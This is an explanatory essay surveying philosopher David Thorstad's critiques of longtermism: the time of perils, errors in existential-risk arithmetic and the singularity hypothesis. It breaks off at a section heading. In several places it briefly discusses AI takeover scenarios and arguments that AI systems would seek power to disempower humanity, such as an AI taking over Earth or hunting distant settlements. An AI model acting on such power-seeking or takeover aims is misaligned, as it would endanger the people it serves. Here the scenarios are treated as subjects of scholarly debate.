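# David Thorstad's critique of effective altruism's claims about existential risk and AI

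## Who David Thorstad is and which claims he disputes

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In academic papers and on his blog, Reflective Altruism, he argues that many effective altruists overrate the value of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He also thinks they have weak grounds for expecting such a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). He shares much of the movement's moral outlook and worked among its members for three years.

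According to Vanderbilt University's *David Thorstad CV*, he studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College, finished a doctorate at Harvard in May 2020 and joined Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that July. The institute had ties to the EA community. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he told them that his contract there reserved half of his time for work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in strong versions, the top one. He moved to Vanderbilt in August 2023. He has never joined the movement, but its donors have helped pay for his work. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he said that EA money mainly funded his Oxford post and that he held a grant at the time of the interview from the Survival and Flourishing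 Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley.

His other line of research is bounded rationality, which he described in a 2020 interview with the American Philosophical Association (APA) as the study of what rationality requires of agents with limited cognitive resources and abilities. He has since published a book on it, *Inquiry Under Bounds*.

Thorstad started the blog around the start of 2023 and first called it Ineffective Altruism. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) explained that he changed the name because it had a stronger effect on readers than he intended and overlapped with an online discussion he wanted no part in. The blog includes long series on billionaire philanthropy, who feels welcome in the movement, how its members form their beliefs, and risks he thinks they have exaggerated. He said most of his readers are effective altruists.

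### Why extinction came to look uniquely bad

Effective altruists first became known for their work in global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell, founded in 2007, looked for the organisations that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and recommended charities that prevent malaria or encourage childhood vaccination. Thorstad admires this work. He told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists pushed philanthropy towards evidence when donors were wasting a lot of money, and that some effective altruists give away half their income or more, or donate a kidney to a stranger.

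The interest in extinction goes back further, to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

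Counting only deaths gives the opposite ranking. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills about 7.9 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit's ranking makes sense once the count includes people who do not yet exist. Eighty million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might go on for millions of years. If nobody survives, those descendants will never live or produce any art, science or philosophy.

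Longtermists quantify this thought using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose 2021 paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* Pierson and Gibert summarise, note that humanity would have about 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. If, for illustration, each of those 2,000 centuries holds ten billion lives, the future holds 20 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 200,000 lives, one hundred-millionth of that total. Saving as many people today would cost a billion dollars at the $5,000 per life that Thorstad quotes for effective health charities. Longtermists often assume a far larger future population, spread across other planets, which makes reducing extinction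 risk look even better by comparison.

Anyone who does this calculation assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive the other 1,999. Thorstad's best-known argument begins with that assumption.

Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, though most EA funding in 2022 still went to global health and wellbeing. Thorstad told them that he sees three waves in the movement, which focused first on global health, poverty and animals, then on longtermism from about 2020, and then on AI in 2024 and 2025. In the third wave, some effective altruists have begun to argue that people need not be longtermists to worry about AI. Thorstad also traces the longtermist turn partly to transhumanism, an older movement that aims to use technology to transform the human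 condition, though he grants that the argument from the size of the future is decent.

### High risk and astronomical value

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, discusses two claims that many philosophers hold together. Existential risk pessimism says that existential risk this century is very high, for which he uses a working figure of 20%. The astronomical value thesis says that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value.

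He cites three estimates for the first claim. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by the same year. AI accounts for most of the risk in Ord's estimate. He put the risk from AI whose goals conflict with human ones at about one in ten over the next century, compared with one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten thousand for all natural hazards together.

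The three estimates cover different outcomes. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, while the conference figure covers only extinction. Rees's covers a collapse from which people might rebuild, which makes it closer to Parfit's first war than to the second. The conference median also comes from people who had chosen to spend time on global catastrophes and may well have been more worried than other experts. Still, two of the three figures are close to 20%, so Thorstad's choice of that number is fair to the people he is arguing with.

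Thorstad argues that pessimism, the first claim, tends to weaken the case for the second, even though a likely danger usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. People who face a high risk in every century cannot expect much of a future to save. He thinks the pessimist has one good reply, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. He doubts that hypothesis. His argument does not commit him to the 20% figure, and he told Into AI Safety that he thinks the risk is a lot lower than people suppose.

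He also disputes two claims about AI. The first is the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The second is that AI systems with many different goals would all seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

### From drafts to papers

Thorstad has released some of his arguments in more than one version. His argument about high risk first appeared in March 2022 in a Global Priorities Institute working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" (Thorstad, 2022). The 2023 version, which went to *Philosophy and Public Affairs* as *High risk, low reward*, uses the same models but describes the hypothesis more mildly as "not well supported". A companion paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes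 other ways people inflate the value of reducing risk. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, which the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted, he argues that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its defenders suppose.

Thorstad's work on AI came out more slowly. He began *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* around 2021, when he thought the hypothesis was already losing some of its popularity. He chose it because serious philosophers, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, had defended it in enough detail for a scholarly reply. A draft paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), then examined mathematical results that people cite as proof that AI systems will tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) examines an informal argument alongside the theorems.

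In a comment on a forum for effective altruists, Thorstad recounted that an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* had rejected an earlier submission on the theorems on the grounds that the arguments it attacked were too poor to deserve a reply. The editor called part of that literature "bad philosophy of mind and futurism" and worried that even a hostile paper might make it look respectable. Thorstad says this is the most common reason his papers on effective altruism are rejected, and that most of his academic readers have less confidence in the claims he criticises than he does.

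Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The bookseller Schweitzer Online dates the book to September 2025, and its case opens with the Greaves and MacAskill paper. In October 2025, he told Into AI Safety that his next project was a book made from the papers, *Beyond Longtermism*. He wants it to combine many ordinary, overlapping objections that each require readers to accept little, rather than rely on a single fatal flaw in longtermism, because a claim strong enough to defeat longtermism by itself is usually hard to believe. He wants to close the book with a case for helping people in the short and medium term.

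### Conceding the ethics

Thorstad mostly avoids two quicker ways to resist the argument from the size of the future, which are to deny that it is good to create additional happy people and to deny that tiny probabilities of enormous gains should guide action. In 2023 he wrote that he accepted or was sympathetic to consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results), totalism (the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing) and maximising expected value. His models in *High risk, low reward* are compatible with all three, and his stated aim there is to meet the pessimist "on her own turf". A longtermist who rejects his conclusion therefore has to dispute his models or his facts.

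He even listed fanaticism among the views he found congenial. In decision theory, fanaticism holds that for any guaranteed good, even a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. If 10<sup>40</sup> people might live in the future, a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of securing their existence is worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives in expectation, far more than any health charity can save. By October 2025 he said he no longer knew where he stood. But he told Into AI Safety that his opponents have a point, because the alternatives to fanaticism are awkward too. If there is a ceiling on how good the world can be, and a world of ten billion people gets halfway to it, then no number of extra people could add more value than the first ten billion did.

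Thorstad does not concede the probabilities. In Part 10 of Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* series, he objects to writers who assign a "nontrivial" probability to a strong and implausible claim and then rely on the high stakes to make their case. The problem is that anyone can name more claims of that kind. Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God, has the same problem, because one can as easily imagine a different god who rewards different people. Thorstad wants extensive argument for a probability before anyone uses it in the calculation.

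Thorstad applies the rule to himself, and his papers give no personal probability for claims such as the time of perils hypothesis. He explained on the forum that he has not given adequate grounds for one, and that referees would make him take it out. This is scrupulous, but an effective altruist who reasons by expected value needs to know whether "not well supported" means one chance in ten or one in a billion, because with stakes this large, one chance in ten could still justify most of what longtermists do.

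His preference for peer-reviewed work also limits the critique. His papers leave out much of what people now say in favour of taking existential risk from AI seriously, though his blog covers some of it. He told Into AI Safety that he had written only two papers on the subject because only two arguments had met his standard for a reply, and he complained that people kept sending him forum posts and chat logs. The interviewer, Jacob Haimes, pointed out that AI companies also publish research without peer review.

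### Feeding the hungry

When Haimes asked for his "hottest take", Thorstad answered, "feed the hungry. Heal the sick." He said that many people live on less than $2 a day and that more than a million die each year of preventable, treatable tropical diseases. He recommends malaria nets and direct cash transfers. He suggests choosing between causes by looking at where the money goes, because a cash transfer moves wealth from rich countries to people who need it, while a grant to a research laboratory in California adds to wealth that is already concentrated. He would like to persuade donors to spend less on existential risk, since researchers tend to go where the funding is.

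He also told Into AI Safety that the movement had diverted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", from work such as saving lives for $5,000 each. Haimes's tally for the episode does not support the higher figure. It lists about $180 million in total AI safety spending in 2024, including $136 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly twice as much to global health. A stronger argument for Thorstad's position is that even a modest diversion needs a strong justification under the movement's own standard of putting each extra dollar where it does the most good.

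Thorstad still thinks AI deserves attention, but he would give more of it to military uses, fraud and deepfake pornography. He told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over extinction had made rules on these uses harder to pass. He cited a failed California bill and said that the nearer harms then went without the regulation they needed. But the failure of a broad bill does not show that a narrower one would have passed.

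Thorstad and the longtermists often want the same thing on other dangers. He thinks climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone but that people should still work hard to prevent it. He credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19 and with continuing to warn when others stopped. He disputes the claim that such work is the best use of money because the whole future depends on it. In the introduction to *High risk, low reward*, he writes that reducing existential risk "may yet be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so". In 2023 he replied to a reader of his blog that even a 1% chance of literal extinction this century ought to frighten people enough to change their lives.

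## Whether a high risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad builds his argument about high risk on a model that Toby Ord devised.

### The Simple Model

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that every such catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is

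v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At Thorstad's working figure of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival yields this century's value, v, plus the expected value of later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. For example, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.2%. The first cut adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and the second adds 0.02 points to the chance of a future worth 500.

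On this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is, and no cut is worth more than one extra century of human life. Large cuts are still very valuable. If a century holds ten billion lives, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives, which would cost $5 trillion to save at $5,000 each. But cutting it by a trillionth is worth only a hundredth of a life, so a donor who can buy only tiny reductions may do better by helping the poor.

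### Bigger futures and longer protection

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may be fairer to compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. If f now stands for that absolute reduction, its value is fv/r, which falls as r rises and so weakens the pessimist's case further. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a 20% risk is worth 0.005v, compared with 0.5v for a 0.2% risk. But these formulas leave out cost, and if large risks are cheaper to reduce, pessimism could still strengthen the case for reducing them.

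Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer lives. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one (linear growth), a relative cut is worth fv/r. If it is worth N<sup>2</sup> times as much (quadratic growth), the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup>. Thorstad also tries cubic growth, which might describe settlers spreading through space in every direction. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the values are:

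| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth helps everyone, but it helps optimists far more.

Steady percentage growth is a harder problem for Thorstad's argument. If each century is 25% better than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.22% a year, growth offsets a 20% extinction risk per century, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Every future century then adds the same expected value, and the total grows without limit. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot last. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000 would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries, and becoming a million times richer does not make a person a million times better off.

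Thorstad's conclusion does hold at 25% growth per century if growth stops after 100 centuries. Each century would by then be worth about five billion times the present one, but a 10% cut in risk would be worth only 2.6v. With 50% growth per century over the same period, the cut would be worth about 20 million v.

Another hope is to lower risk permanently, perhaps by founding lasting institutions. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N centuries, while cutting risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Even the 90% cut leaves a 2% risk in each century, so humanity could not expect to last very long.

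### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist does best to drop the assumption of constant risk and adopt the time of perils hypothesis. Let N be the number of centuries for which risk stays at r before it falls to a lower level, r<sub>l</sub>. Let V<sub>SAFE</sub> be the value of the future once the danger has passed, which is v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

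fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>V<sub>SAFE</sub>.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, and it is always less than v. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. If v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036v from the two dangerous centuries and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999 = 15.98v from the centuries after them. The total is about 16v, or 160 times the 0.1v that the Simple Model gives. (The draft's prose gives 160 centuries for this case, but that figure is for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the total drops to about 0.4v.

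Thorstad compares a high risk of extinction to a person's 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, it makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

The formula also restores the ordinary view that a likely disaster deserves more effort than an unlikely one. With two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if that risk is 20%, but only about 2v if it is 2%. The second term rises with r until r reaches 1/N, so someone who expects a short time of perils is right to think that a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable.

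### Wisdom, wealth and space

The pessimist still needs a reason to expect risk to fall by a factor of 200 or more, and soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that humanity would be safe once it became wise enough. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He argues that the government of a united world would have twenty times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5% of the world's people, and so at most twenty times as much reason to care about safety. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. But his calculation leaves out that states often build dangerous weapons because they fear each other, and uniting the world would remove that motive.

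Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model gives a more precise reason. It divides the economy into two sectors, one that makes consumer goods and one that makes safety goods. Risk is proportional to C<sup>ε</sup>/H<sup>β</sup>, where C and H are the outputs of consumer goods and safety goods, and ε and β set how strongly each affects risk. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under certain conditions the best allocation drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

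Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises three doubts. First, in the model, risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Second, safety research can create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Third, countries tend to underspend on safety because each would rather leave the cost to others. These are good reasons not to rely on the theorem, but they do not show that risk will stay high.

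The third ground is space settlement. Living on more than one planet would protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural hazards make up very little of the risk that worries pessimists. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI that had taken over Earth, or a group determined to spread an engineered disease. Settlements light years apart might be safer, but people will not build them for many millennia, and by then N is too large.

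In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall replies that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, cut off communication and guard against intrusion, and a few survivors would be enough for a long future. A commenter objected that a hostile AI could send a probe after them, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to attack such remote settlements. His reply makes it more believable that risk will eventually be low, but it does less to show that the perilous period will be short.

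### The ground Thorstad leaves out

A fourth possibility is that AI itself will end the time of perils. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single entity in control of civilisation could manage the other risks. Thorstad sets the question aside in a footnote as too difficult to settle within the paper.

This gap matters most for people who prioritize AI risk. They think AI accounts for most of the present danger, and many also think that a superintelligent system with good goals would protect humanity from the rest. On that view, building such a system could both shorten the perilous period and lower the risk afterward. If this happened this century and left a risk of 0.01% in each later century, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 200v. Rendall says the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

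In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall distinguishes risks that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids, from risks confined to a transition. Superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once. Rendall concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign system kept a permanent advantage over its rivals. That would be difficult, since a single later failure could end the advantage.

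### Three alleged errors in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that longtermists make three mistakes in their published calculations: they confuse cumulative risk with risk per century, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations change. This is the working-paper version of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

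Bostrom makes the first error in his best-known example. He assumes that Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives over a billion years, and infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million of them. The inference holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, risk must stay below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. Such a small reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require a huge reduction in risk per century, much of it in centuries that people today cannot control.

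To illustrate the second error, Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%, and assume that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. In one of their three models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But humanity could avoid extinction from a pandemic and still die out from another cause. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

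Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health work at about $100 per year of life, so the correction reverses the ranking. But the result varies with the inputs, and the model with the highest biological risk gives $250 to $1,000 after both corrections. All these figures also depend on the assumption that total risk never falls, which anyone who believes in a time of perils rejects.

The third error is to count how many people a planet could hold instead of how many are likely to live there. William MacAskill imagines 50 quadrillion future people if humanity survives on Earth for another 500 million years. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births in total if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Thorstad does not think a few high-fertility groups will reverse the population decline, because birth rates are falling in those groups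 too and children often do not share their parents' wish for large families.

Space settlement does not remove the problem. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on extinction risk is better than spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years building up each colony before moving on, Thorstad finds that the risk must be below about 0.145%. He grants that these limits might not apply to digital minds designed to multiply.

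### What a small chance is worth

A person who maximises expected value can weigh each model by how likely they think it is, and an unlikely model can then supply most of the expected value. The following example comes from neither Thorstad nor his critics. Someone might give 10% credence to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and then leaves a risk of 0.01% per century, and 90% to the Simple Model, with a present risk of 20% per century in both. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v under the time of perils, which contributes 16v to the average. The same cut is worth only 0.1v under the Simple Model, which contributes 0.09v. The time of perils would contribute less than the Simple Model only if credence in it fell below about one in 1,600.

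Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. Rendall notes that a 0.1% annual risk gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Someone who thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should put the chance at 18%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and calls this a subjective judgement.

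*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research group Rethink Priorities, compares twenty combinations of risk and growth. It considers an action that cuts risk by 0.01% of its current level for five years. In a time of perils, this action is worth about 0.009 years of present human life if every year has the same value, and about 55,000 years if value grows cubically. A second dangerous period lowers these figures by only about a fifth. A time of perils alone therefore does not guarantee that the action has astronomical value, and much depends on how good the future becomes.

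In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad doubted that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, on the grounds that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false." The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks Thorstad overlooked the effect of small credences, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. Chappell is right that "probably false" is too weak to support a conclusion about expected value.

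In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the same kind of reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, preventing extinction becomes 100 times less valuable. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, the expected number is 10<sup>48</sup>, and dividing it by 100 hardly matters. The same reasoning applies to falling birth rates, because a 1% chance that humanity chooses to fill space only divides the expected number by another 100. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might create vast numbers of digital minds.

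Thorstad answered on Reflective Altruism later that month. Besides his general complaint about unsupported probabilities, he pointed out that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10<sup>−15</sup>. Longtermists also discount for other doubts, such as whether their moral theory is correct, and he thinks their case could not withstand a dozen such discounts.

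Whether they can depends on the size of each discount. Twelve discounts to 1% would reduce 10<sup>52</sup> lives to 10<sup>28</sup>. But after eight, the probability is already 10<sup>−16</sup>. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring any probability below 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, so by then only people who accept fanaticism would find the argument persuasive. If each claim deserves a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> instead of 1%, four discounts are enough to remove all 52 zeroes.

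A probability as low as 10<sup>−15</sup> is hard to defend for the time of perils hypothesis. The pessimist already accepts that risk is high now, and the hypothesis's other claims support one another, since whatever cut risk ten-thousandfold might well last. In the forum discussion of Thorstad's post, David Mathers pointed out that people want to survive and will work towards it, which makes the hypothesis more plausible than an arbitrary story about the future. A constant 20% risk is also a strong claim, because it means nothing people do over thousands of years will make them safer.

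Thorstad's argument is stronger when he questions the basis for the higher credences. Wisdom, wealth and space settlement would reduce risk only slowly or uncertainly, which means that much of the credence has to rest on AI. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post noted that this makes the case much less attractive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

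## Whether AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a sustained and accelerating rate as they improve themselves, leading to a break in human history after which machines control humanity's fate. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes that their intelligence will grow in this way.

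I. J. Good gave the classic argument for rapid self-improvement in 1966. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. If each gain is instead a tenth smaller than the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never triples.

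### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. Most advocates therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, where each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date.

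In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. This equation reproduces his figures:

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with I = 1 at the start and k = ln 2/18 per month.

The 1 inside the brackets stands for a constant effort by human researchers, and the I beside it stands for the system's own effort. The I outside the brackets means that improvement gets easier as intelligence rises. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2<sup>t/18</sup>, where t is the time in months. Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, when the left side reaches two-thirds, and becomes infinite at 18 months, when the left side reaches 1. Without the system's own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI. Intelligence then doubles every 18 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 15 years.

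No real system becomes infinitely intelligent, so the practical question is how far growth gets before the growth model stops applying. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a true singularity requires growth to compound infinitely many times within a finite period. If AI improves in separate generations, each must take less time than the last, and the times must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A fixed minimum time for training a new system would rule that out.

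Thorstad uses world population to warn against extrapolating from rapid growth. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extrapolated hyperbolic growth to predict an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Why growth might slow

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible enough to need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four more specific reasons to expect slower growth.

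One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but only because companies kept adding labour and capital. Research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research might handle a large stock of existing knowledge better than people do, but Thorstad argues that they would be fishing in the same pond. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI. Researchers have already made one-time gains by removing duplicated text from training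 data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI cuts 90 of them to almost nothing. The other ten days remain, so the project goes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration but a much weaker one against a dangerous burst, since research at ten times the usual speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

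He also points to physical limits. By 2019 transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risked overheating the chip, and a new factory cost billions of dollars. These limits apply most directly to hardware, so someone who expects better software to drive the explosion can accept them. They leave open how much software can still improve.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in all five areas they studied, which were chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

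He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, as performance does in the five domains, but not for every relationship in which intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. If intelligence grew with the square root of computing power, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power would make a system ten times as intelligent, and exponential growth in computing power would still produce exponential growth in intelligence.

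Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess and Go, players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A player whose rating rises steadily therefore has exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent. Advocates who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence likewise need to specify a scale on which that number is meaningful.

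### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's version of the argument, published in 2010, rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If so, the gains in Good's chain of machines never shrink. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability explains why Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

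Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so his success is little evidence of the returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, and a single example is not enough to support a claim about every future generation of AI.

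Bostrom offers more detail. He divides the effort going into improvement, which he calls optimisation power, by recalcitrance, meaning the effort each unit of improvement takes. An explosion needs high effort while recalcitrance stays low. He gives five reasons why it might stay low:

- Engineers could quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain.
- They could train systems on far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress.
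- They could run them on more or faster hardware.
- One clever software insight might be all that is missing.
- A system's general reasoning might become good enough to take over the work of improving it.

Thorstad finds it plausible that the first three could improve AI, but sees no reason to think they would do so for long enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks the other two only restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

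Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. He illustrates this with a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows, and that doubling a chip's capacity does not double its intelligence. Historically, then, chips became harder to improve. This is his most damaging point against Bostrom, because the model does not produce hyperbolic growth unless recalcitrance falls.

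Thorstad has softened his wording. In the 2022 draft of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the published abstract, he calls them "undersupported", and he now recommends "low credence". Yet he still writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", adding only that others may disagree. His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom do not justify that much confidence, because they show that two arguments fail, and a better argument for the same conclusion might succeed.

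### A weaker singularity

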